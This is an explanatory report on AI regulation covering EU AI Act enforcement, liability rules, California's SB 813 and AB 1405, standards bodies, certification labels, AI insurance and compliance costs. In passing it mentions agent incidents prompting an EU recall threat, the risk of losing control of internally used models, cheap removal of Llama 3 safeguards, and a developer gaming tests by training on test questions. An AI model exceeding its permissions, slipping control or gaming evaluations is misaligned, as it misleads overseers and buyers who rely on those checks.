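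On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall is the most severe measure in the Act, and the Commission had not previously threatened one publicly over specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself rather than rely on developers' accounts (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). In November it was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

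Under the Act, a developer can sell a model before officials examine it. As with the American suspension of Fable 5, customers can lose a model they have come to rely on. But the Act sets out the developer's duties in advance and gives officials several milder measures to try before a recall. It is uncertain whether the Commission would withdraw a model that millions of Europeans use. If developers think it would not, its power to do so will have little effect on what they release.

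### High-risk systems and the postponement of 2026

Products built on frontier models fall under different rules. If a company uses the model from the example to rank job applicants, the recruitment tool is a "high-risk" system. Kierans and colleagues stress that this category depends on a system's intended use, while systemic risk depends on the underlying model's capabilities. In Laufer and colleagues' terms, the Act puts duties on both the generalist and the specialist.

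Before selling a high-risk system, its maker has to carry out a conformity assessment, declare that the system meets the requirements and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. For most stand-alone systems, the maker does the assessment itself. Frontier models don't get a CE mark, so the mark on a recruitment tool is not an official judgement that the model inside it is safe.

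| | Frontier model | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| What brings it under the rules | Capability, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Intended use, such as recruitment or credit checks |
| What happens before sale | Tests, risk reduction and documentation | Conformity assessment and CE mark |
| Main guide to compliance | Code of practice | Harmonised standards, still unfinished in mid-2026 |
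| When the duties apply | Since 2 August 2025 for new models | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

The dates in the right-hand column used to be earlier. The rules were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, and to AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The law firm Cooley gives the package's date of entry into force as 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI built into products.

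Missing standards were a large part of the reason for the delay. The law firm Cobalt calls the delay practical, because the harmonised standards, the conformity assessment arrangements and the Commission's guidelines were all unfinished. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the delay was also meant to give companies the standards before the requirements took effect. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, said the aim was to give policymakers more time to write the standards.

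The lack of standards therefore delayed the law while the products stayed on sale. A company selling a recruitment tool in August 2026 could keep selling it without a conformity assessment, although data-protection and discrimination law still applied. If the original date had stood, it would have had to interpret the requirements without standards, and might have withdrawn the tool until its lawyers were satisfied. The postponement probably kept some products on the market that would otherwise have left it.

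The Act may also bring some launches forward, because it has a grace period for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains how the Omnibus clarified who benefits from this period. In general, such a system comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company with a tool almost ready in late November 2027 will have a good reason to start selling it before 2 December.

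The rules for frontier models were not postponed. The code of practice supporting them was ready before the duties began, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on the planned day. This suggests that a quickly written code can keep a law on schedule where formal standards cannot. The comparison is imperfect because the frontier rules affect a few companies with large legal departments, while the high-risk rules affect many ordinary firms, and there is more political support for giving those firms a delay.

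### Launch dates in Europe

Several AI products have reached the EU later than the United States, but the best-known delays involved privacy or competition rules rather than product law. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023, after Ireland's data-protection regulator said it had received too little information about privacy, and released it there a month later. Meta held back its AI assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to the company's plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. That month Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, citing competition rules that require it to open its devices to rivals.

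The decisions by Google, Meta and Apple all came before the AI Act entered into force, so the Act cannot have required any of them. The evidence about the cause is better for Google and Meta, because a regulator had intervened. Apple gave its own explanation, and it had an interest in blaming a competition law it opposed.

Showing that the AI Act delays frontier models would require European and American release dates for each model released since August 2025, along with the developer's reasons for any gap. According to etailment, the Commission did not answer when journalists asked in September 2026 which versions of the models were available in the EU. Even a clear gap might not be due to the AI Act, because a product that stores personal conversations also comes under privacy law.

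### Liability after a compliant release

A developer can still be liable for harm caused by a product that met the rules for sale. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective.

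A developer that followed every rule gets no matching presumption in its favour. It can offer its compliance as evidence, but compliance excuses it only if the law required the feature that made the product defective. A presumption of conformity under the AI Act therefore helps a developer much more in a dispute with the Commission than in one with a victim. The EU had also planned a separate AI liability directive, but Kierans and colleagues note that it abandoned the plan in early 2025.

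In the United States, part of the argument is over whether a chatbot is a product, because product-liability law usually favours victims more than negligence law does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after a teenage user's suicide. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. This early ruling let the case continue but did not find the app defective, and it does not bind other courts.

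Under negligence law, a company has to take reasonable care, and following common practice is not always enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The researchers conclude that voluntary safety standards can already have legal force in America, since a court may use them to judge what was reasonable. A developer can cite its compliance with a respected standard as some evidence of care, and a victim's lawyer can use a failure to comply as an argument against the developer.

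Kierans and colleagues would go further and reward certified developers with a cap on liability, as American law has done for nuclear power since 1957. They also argue that strict documentation rules have helped aviation to innovate by making legal risks clearer. A cap would make a developer's maximum liability easier to calculate, but victims of a very large accident would not be fully compensated.

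### The safe harbour that California dropped

SB 813, a bill by the Californian state senator Jerry McNerney, was the clearest attempt to turn a safety certificate into a legal defence. Its March 2025 version would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured somebody or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence except against claims of intentional misconduct. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

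*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, was highly critical. It gave the hypothetical example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on public roads anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee's staff thought a certified company would have little reason to look for new dangers and might prefer not to know about them. They also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients.

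Business groups also opposed the bill, even though it offered companies immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying organisations. The bill's academic supporters replied that independent experts could keep up with the technology better than a government agency, and that legal clarity would encourage wider adoption.

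McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which sets out the bill's successive versions, shows that later drafts dropped the presumption too. By the summer of 2026, the bill proposed a state commission to write safety standards for auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), but the commission was also later dropped.

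Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The law does not require developers to use them before releasing a model. It also contains no safe harbour. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

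A hypothetical example shows what the changes were worth. A developer expects to earn $100 million from a product with a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $4 billion of damage, so the developer's expected liability is $200 million. A certificate or audit costs $10 million. Suppose a rebuttable presumption would defeat 40 per cent of claims and an audit used as evidence would defeat 10 per cent.

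| Legal effect of the certificate or audit | Expected liability | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate or audit | $200 million | −$100 million |
| Complete defence (March 2025) | $0 | $90 million |
| Rebuttable presumption (April 2025) | $120 million | −$30 million |
| Evidence only (signed law) | $180 million | −$90 million |

With the complete defence, the developer would release a product expected to do more damage than it earns, because the victims bear the cost. With the presumption, it would not do so on these figures. If the work needed for certification also halved the chance of an accident, expected liability under the presumption would fall to $60 million and the developer would make $30 million. A safe harbour can therefore lead a developer to release a product that has become safer, but a complete defence protects the developer even if the product is no safer. The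 example assumes that the developer could pay the damages, which many companies could not.

The signed law will probably change little in California's courts. The state's Consumer Attorneys, who represent victims, had argued in 2025 that judges could already consider whether a company had followed meaningful industry standards.

From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to join a public register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not examine their own work, or assign anyone who had a material role at the company in the subject of the audit during the previous year. They must also report what they could not check. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the signed version bars them only while the audit is under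 way. AB 1405 has no liability shield for developers either.

Legislators seem to have foreseen that companies might present an audit as official approval. Both laws require the agency to publish a notice that it does not endorse the AI systems (SB 813) or the registered auditors (AB 1405). But *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called SB 813 a "landmark" law and a clear message that California was taking the lead on AI's safety risks. A developer can ignore the law entirely and still benefit if voters take that message to mean that somebody is now checking the models.

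### Whether standards bodies can keep up

A presumption of conformity is useful only if the standard behind it is good and arrives in time. Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, doubt that traditional standards bodies can produce such standards for frontier AI. They interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, and their case study was the problem of making language models fairer.

A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. OpenAI released two flagship models within 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, about a seventh of the shortest ISO schedule. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi think they are still too slow and allow less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to write the rules for themselves.

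The interviewees also described unequal participation. One said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours. Efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers sometimes reopened nearly settled questions. OpenAI and several other advanced developers were largely absent. Some questions also have no technical answer. For example, one participant said that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain.

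Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should write general standards for well-understood matters, such as how a company manages risk, and leave the newest problems alone. Quicker organisations would supply the detailed tests, which government safety institutes and industry consortia already write. If Roberts and Ziosi are right, a presumption of conformity for a frontier model would rest mainly on how well the developer is organised, and would show much less about whether the model is dangerous.

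During the debate on California's SB 813, TechNet, an American technology industry group, urged the state to build on ISO and the American National Standards Institute instead of creating new bodies. It said state agencies had worked successfully with them on air quality and motor vehicles. TechNet's members would have more influence in those organisations than in certifying bodies that excluded them. But its point about experience has some weight, since a new body can also be slow and has no reputation to lose.

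Another reply is that fixed standards do go out of date, so they should be easier to change. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a permanent group of independent researchers within the EU's AI institutions to keep revising the standards for testing models. They wanted tests to measure what they are meant to measure, predict behaviour outside the laboratory, give the same result when repeated and run easily on other organisations' computers. As an example of failure, they cited Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which checked whether the model would agree to harmful requests. Anyone could download the model and cheaply remove its safeguards, so the result was weak evidence of the danger in practice.

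A frequently updated standard would be more accurate but less convenient for developers, because a model that passes in March might fail a new version in June. A presumption of conformity appeals to companies partly because it stays the same while they plan a product. The EU would have to decide whether models already on sale must meet each new version, and requiring this would remove some of the certainty that standards are supposed to provide.

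### Whether AI is a product

These proposals all improve product law. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Leicht argues that product law is the wrong kind of law for advanced AI. He says that product rules count a product's harms one field at a time and have no good way of weighing them against benefits elsewhere. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor may also make it useful to a criminal, and a developer cannot easily remove the harmful use without losing the good one. Each regulator or pressure group sees only the harms in its own field, so restrictions accumulate until the technology loses much of its value or a political backlash removes all the rules at once.

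He also argues that an autonomous agent may act in ways that neither its developer nor its user chose, which makes it hard to hold either responsible. He adds that some harms come from many products together. For example, if smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, no regulator could have discovered this by examining the first iPhone.

Leicht would regulate what goes into AI instead. His examples include transparency rules for developers, limits on who controls computing power, and more work on keeping AI systems under control. He accepts that this means tolerating some scams, job losses and crimes that product rules might have prevented.

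Amodei replies, in effect, that people already know how to regulate useful things that can kill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his June 2026 essay, which compares AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs". Drugs are a good counterexample to Leicht's first argument, because regulators approve medicines with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough. The drug comparison is less useful for a general-purpose model, whose benefits and harms fall on different people across thousands of uses.

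Leicht's objection applies more to some parts of the EU's law than to others. He cites the AI Act as an example of overlapping requirements, and the recruitment tool described earlier is indeed subject to rules on its use and relies on a model that has its own rules. But the Act's duties on frontier models depend on how much computation was used in training, which is one of the inputs he wants governments to look at.

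His most serious criticism is that product law misses models a company uses only internally, even though the company could lose control of them. The Commission's reaction to the OpenAI incidents suggests that this gap is narrower than he thought. Although some of the incidents happened during testing, officials could still question OpenAI about them and threaten its access to the European market, because it sold other models there. They would have much less leverage over a developer that sold nothing in Europe.

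## How certificates and insurance affect buyers

A developer that has met every legal rule still has to find customers. A hospital considering an AI system for sorting referral letters can try it for a few weeks, but a trial that short won't show how often the system makes a rare and dangerous mistake. The seller usually knows more about this than the hospital does. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know more than buyers, using the market for second-hand cars, where faulty ones are called "lemons".

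### Lemons and minimum standards

Buyers who can't tell a good car from a lemon will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer even less. In the extreme case nobody trades, although many buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems, which can appear highly accurate but have hidden defects.

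In 1979 another economist, Hayne Leland, analysed a minimum quality standard as a remedy. The standard removes the worst sellers, buyers then pay more for what is left, and better sellers come back, so the market can grow even though the law has banned part of it. Leland found that a standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality and good quality is cheap to supply. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will often set it too high, because keeping out competitors raises prices. Critics of AI companies' plans to regulate themselves more often fear that the standard will be too low.

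In a hypothetical example, developers offer hospitals 60 safe AI systems and 40 unsafe ones at $100,000 each. A safe system is worth $300,000 to a hospital, and an unsafe one costs it $500,000 in mistakes and repairs. A hospital that can't tell them apart expects to lose $20,000 per system, not counting the purchase price, so it doesn't buy.

Suppose that a tester certifies 95 per cent of the safe systems and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. A certified system then has a 57/65 (about 88 per cent) chance of being safe and is worth about $202,000 on average. The hospital buys it and expects to gain $102,000. The table compares this certificate with two worse ones, assuming that each certified system has one buyer.

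| Certificate | Systems bought | Unsafe systems in use | Hospitals' total gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Passes 95% of safe and 20% of unsafe systems | 65 | 8 | $6.6 million |
| Passes 95% of safe and 45% of unsafe systems | 75 | 18 | $0.6 million |
| Passes everything, but hospitals think it is as strict as the first | 100 | 40 | −$12 million |

A hospital will buy a system if it thinks the system is at least 75 per cent likely to be safe. A tester can therefore pass nearly half of the unsafe systems and still persuade hospitals to buy ones they would otherwise refuse. Hospitals had been buying nothing before certification, so even the strictest certificate in the table increases the number of unsafe systems in use from none to eight. If hospitals had already been using all 100 systems and then kept only the certified ones, that number would have fallen from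 40 to eight. So a certificate can increase trust and purchases whether harm goes up or down.

The example counts only the hospitals' own losses. If criminals use a model to attack another company, the developer's customers don't pay for the damage, so even well-informed customers may not care whether a certificate covers that danger.

### Confidence in a whole class of products

A certificate like this one covers a single product. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, argued that official approval can also change what buyers expect of every product on the market. They were writing after the financial crisis, when the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed a safety commission for mortgages and credit cards. They mainly compared such financial products with medicines.

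In the model, the regulator can make a firm test its product before sale and can block the sale. Neither side knows the product's true quality, but the regulator demands more than the firm does. In a simplified example, both know of three successes in ten trials, and the regulator requires an estimated success rate above 32 per cent. The firm can't get approval at 30 per cent, so it pays for another trial. A success raises the estimate to 4/11, or 36 per cent, and the product goes on sale. A failure lowers it to 27 per cent, and the firm has to test again or give up. Without the regulator's veto, the firm would have sold the product at once and saved the cost of the trial.

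Across many products, this testing leaves buyers less uncertain about what they are getting. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that people will use more of the approved products and switch more readily to better ones, even if approval does little or nothing to improve safety. They say this holds even for buyers who don't mind risk. That is surprising, because someone who can easily drop a bad product has little to lose by trying an uncertain one. The conclusion is more convincing for a hospital that would need a year to replace a system than for a person trying out a chatbot.

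Buyers' confidence in this model is justified because it is based on real information. The model assumes that others can observe the tests, that the tests are unbiased, and that nobody can predict their results. If one of these assumptions fails without buyers noticing, they will be more confident than the evidence justifies. For instance, a developer that has trained its AI model on the test questions can roughly predict the results.

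Reviews under Executive Order 14409 include neither of the regulator's powers, and the cyber tests are classified, so the reviews give a bank little reason to feel safer. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would include both powers, but its tests would be secret, so buyers would have to trust the tester's account of the results.

Finding out whether approval increases sales requires data. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town used the different testing rules for medical devices in America and Europe to study how testing affects the market. A similar study of AI may become possible after December 2027, when the EU's high-risk rules are due to apply to recruitment tools that companies also sell in the United States.

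### Experiments with AI labels

The evidence on AI so far comes mostly from surveys and online experiments. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 Swiss residents, chosen to match the population by age and gender. Each survey respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. They rated both from 0 to 100, read about an existing Swiss label for digital services, then rated the same systems again as if they had earned the label.

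| Rating out of 100 | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label raised all four ratings, and more so where the stakes were high. But everyone gave ratings both before and after seeing the label, so some people may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. The label also gives less information about the AI than people might think. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Some of the 12 people interviewed wanted to know how accurate the system was and worried that a label without that information could lead to "blind trust". Only two thought the phrase "fair user interaction" matched its meaning on the label.

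de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the before-and-after problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. In the first two of their three experiments, 128 and 232 people, recruited mainly through social media, imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to assess candidates. In the second experiment, a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised people's intention to use such systems by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. The third had 846 participants, recruited to resemble the British population, and the same label raised the average only from 3.4 to 4.0. The smaller figure is probably the better guide. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, they found no sign that the label mattered more when the stakes were high.

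Their third experiment also found that labels reduced interest in unlabelled systems. People who saw a labelled system alongside an unlabelled one rated their intention to use the unlabelled one at 3.0, compared with 3.3 among people who saw no labels. A company that labels its system may therefore win some of its customers from competitors without persuading many new people to use AI.

Another experiment found almost no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let a financial adviser invest any part of it. One group got an AI adviser with no quality assurance. A second got one certified by TÜV, which Germans know from car inspections, and a third got one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group got a certified human.

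| Adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences among the three AI advisers were small enough to be chance, although the study could have missed a small real effect. The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better, even though hardly anyone could have followed it. Later, learning whether their investment had made or lost money affected participants' trust far more than any certificate had.

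The wording of the certificates may explain part of the disagreement. Tausch and colleagues told people that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, whereas de Almeida and colleagues told people that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. If the disclaimer explains the difference, a certificate that states its limits may do less to sell a product than one that doesn't. The issuer's reputation also seems to matter. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued them.

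A certificate may damage trust if the product disappoints. In a 2026 experiment, as summarised by the vendor OwnYourAI, people lost more trust in an unreliable AI system when it was certified, because they had expected more of it. If so, a developer that expects repeat business would have a reason not to certify a weak product.

None of these experiments recorded a real purchase or accident. The participants were also members of the public deciding on their own behalf, whereas a bank or hospital has lawyers and security staff who can read the audit report a label is based on.

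### What AI certificates examine

Companies that sell AI to other businesses can already get certificates. One of the best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 on how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and reviews its own work. The certificate shows that a managed process exists, but not that a particular model behaves well under attack. The security blog SimeonOnSecurity compares the standard with ISO 27001, an older one for information security, whose certified users still suffer break-ins.

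Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. A certificate of this kind normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, and the company can release several models in that time without a separate certificate for each. The standard therefore hardly delays any of them, but a buyer also learns little from the certificate about the newest model.

AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, introduced it in 2025 for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Besides checking a company's policies, testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or take actions it has no permission for. The certificate lasts a year, and testers repeat the tests at least every three months. Repeated testing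 suits agents better than a single inspection because an update to the underlying model can change how an agent behaves.

AIUC claims that its certificates and insurance help sellers of AI agents win over large companies that would otherwise hesitate. The claim fits Akerlof's theory, but AIUC profits from both the certificates and the insurance. To test the claim, a study would have to compare certified sellers' completed sales before and after certification with those of similar sellers that never applied. Without that comparison, the certificate may get credit for deals the sellers would have won anyway.

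Purchasing rules can make a certificate matter even to a buyer who isn't persuaded by it. American government agencies generally can't put federal data into a cloud service that lacks a security authorisation from the FedRAMP programme, so a developer without one loses those customers. FedRAMP examines the security of the service rather than the behaviour of the AI. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told agencies to test AI systems that affect people's rights or safety before using them, assess their likely impact and keep monitoring them. A seller with good evidence can speed up the agency's work, but the memorandum did not make any particular AI certificate a condition of sale.

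### What insurance adds

A certificate gives a buyer evidence that an accident is unlikely, while insurance pays if one happens. In the hospital example, an insurer that covered the whole $500,000 loss would have to charge at least $200,000 for an uncertified system, because 40 per cent of those are unsafe. For a system with the strictest certificate, it could charge about $62,000. The hospital can compare the two premiums without understanding the tests, and it has some reason to trust the premiums as a guide to risk, because an insurer that underestimates the danger loses money.

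Insurance at a fair price doesn't make a bad purchase worthwhile. A hospital that paid $200,000 to insure an uncertified system would still lose $120,000 on average. But many buyers will turn down a purchase that is good on average if it carries a small chance of ruin, so insurance can make them willing to buy. It can also give the insurer a reason to demand better safeguards, though less so if the policy has a low limit. With a limit of $100,000, the insurer expects to pay only about $12,000 for each system with the strict certificate, so it has much less reason to inspect the system carefully, even though the hospital can truthfully say that it is insured.

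Frontier models are harder to insure because thousands of products can depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $500,000 each, and each insured product has a 1 per cent chance of causing a full loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $5 million and will rarely pay much more. If all the products use one model and fail together, the expected payout is still $5 million, but the insurer now has a 1 per cent chance of owing $500 million at once.

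Some insurers have tried to keep AI out of ordinary policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company with such a clause in its policy may put off buying an AI agent or ask the seller to provide cover. Specialist policies are also available. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering one through the Lloyd's of London market. It pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at its initial assessment, so a system that was poor from the start would not trigger a payment just by staying poor.

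Good records may make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry, based partly on discussions with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can improve its access to insurance and finance. They also describe how Japan's nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster let serious problems persist despite formal compliance. An insurer that reads only the paperwork could miss similar problems.

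### Steam boilers

Steam boilers are the closest historical case to what supporters of AI insurance have in mind. In April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Some Americans then asked whether steamboats were worth having at all. Congress responded that year with a law requiring owners to have their boats inspected and licensed.

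The certificates issued under the 1838 law were weak evidence to passengers that a steamboat was safe. The law required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Local judges chose the inspectors and struggled to find good ones, because people who understood steamboats often had money invested in building them. Fatal accidents continued. In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law, which listed the permitted boiler materials, made inspectors test each boiler with water under pressure, and required pilots and engineers to hold licences. Steamboats became safer, but enforcement was still local and uneven. In April 1865 the Sultana, which had a badly repaired boiler that broke the rules, exploded near Memphis, killing well over 1,000 of the more than 2,400 people aboard. Congress set up a national inspection service in 1871.

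Private insurers took up inspection too. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own inspectors to examine the boilers it insured. The company could lose money if its inspectors failed to prevent an explosion, while an inspector under the 1838 law lost nothing if a boat he had approved blew up. In 1915 American engineers published a common code for building boilers, which many states later wrote into law.

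The history of steam boilers is better evidence that standards can reduce harm than that they increase sales. Explosions became rarer as rules grew more precise and inspectors more competent, although better steel and engineering also helped. Steamboats were fast and profitable, so they spread quickly before there was any effective inspection. AI has spread in much the same way. Certificates are more likely to matter to cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks than to the millions of people who already use chatbots.

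The 1852 pressure test also established a margin of safety for each boiler that passed, because inspectors could fill it with water at a higher pressure than it would face in use. No comparable test exists for a general-purpose model. Boiler insurers could learn from hundreds of explosions which designs and repairs were dangerous. Insurers of AI agents may build up a similar record of leaked data and wrong answers, but they have no such record of the catastrophes that frontier safety standards are mainly meant to prevent.

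## Compliance costs and competition

Audits, certificates and test reports cost money, and part of that cost is the same however many customers a developer has. Critics of AI regulation think some of the largest developers ask for it because a rule that costs them little may keep smaller rivals out of the market.

### The same cost for firms of different sizes

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in testing staff, outside auditors and lawyers. This figure and the firms in the table are invented. The last column shows what happens if the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

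| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Cost as a share of revenue with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $500 million | 4% | 0% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the cost would barely affect the largest firm but would probably force the smallest to close. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one extra customer, so a firm that stays in the market has no direct reason to raise its prices. The cost affects competition by changing which firms are in the market. Founders who expect to earn $15 million a year before compliance costs would enter if not for the law.

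Even after paying the full compliance cost, the largest firm would gain if the law kept out a rival that would have reduced its profit by more than $20 million a year. A rival would not need to be large to do that to a company with $65 billion in revenue.

Some safety costs are variable. The cost of OpenAI's monitoring, for instance, grows with the amount of model activity it covers. Outside evaluation probably has both fixed and variable costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That averages $200 million a year, which would be 40 per cent of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of $500 million. A smaller developer would have less to evaluate and should pay less, but nobody knows how much less.

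### Where the threshold falls

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both use revenue thresholds, and California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a threshold exempts the smallest firm in the table but still burdens firms just above it. A firm with $500 million in revenue would incur $20 million in compliance costs if it made one more sale. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would need to reach $600 million in revenue to recover those costs. It might hold back a product until it can grow past that point, or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

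Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no products on sale could train a very capable model while staying below the threshold. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, used training costs instead. *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024) gives the bill's initial thresholds, in simplified form, as $100 million to train a model or $10 million to fine-tune one (adapt it with further training).

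A common reply to the entrenchment argument is that testing is cheap compared with training. If compliance costs $20 million, it adds at most 20 per cent to the cost of training any new model that SB 1047 would have covered, and only 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. Investors who can provide $1 billion can provide another $20 million. But the reply fails for a company that spends $10 million fine-tuning a model, because compliance would cost twice as much as the fine-tuning.

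Compliance costs would hinder competition more if training became cheaper. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in August 2026 that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. If it fell to $50 million, a $20 million compliance cost would be a serious obstacle. But a law with a $100 million threshold would no longer cover the model. That would help new competitors, though it might leave a dangerous model outside the rules.

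### What happened after Europe's data protection law

AI safety laws are too new for anyone to know whether they keep firms out of the market. Researchers have studied the same question for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has restricted how organisations of every size collect and use personal data.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half after the law took effect. The apps that were never launched may matter more than those that disappeared, because nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed. If one in a thousand becomes a hit and investors can't tell which, halving the number of new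 apps also halves the number of hits. Using a model of demand and entry, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce app use, and the benefit people get from it, by about a third in the long run.

These effects are large, but the study relies heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law, and Google was also tightening its own rules for apps in those years. The GDPR also limited the use of personal data, which many free apps rely on for advertising income, so an app could have become unprofitable even if compliance had cost nothing. The estimates therefore probably overstate the effect of a fixed cost alone. They also leave out the value of the privacy people gained.

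Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were most likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, with Google's and Facebook's services gaining share. Concentration is usually measured by the sum of squared market shares, which is 0.20 for five equal firms and 0.25 for four, so a 17 per cent rise from 0.20 would go about two-thirds of the way to 0.25.

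By the end of 2018, both changes had faded across the whole market, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

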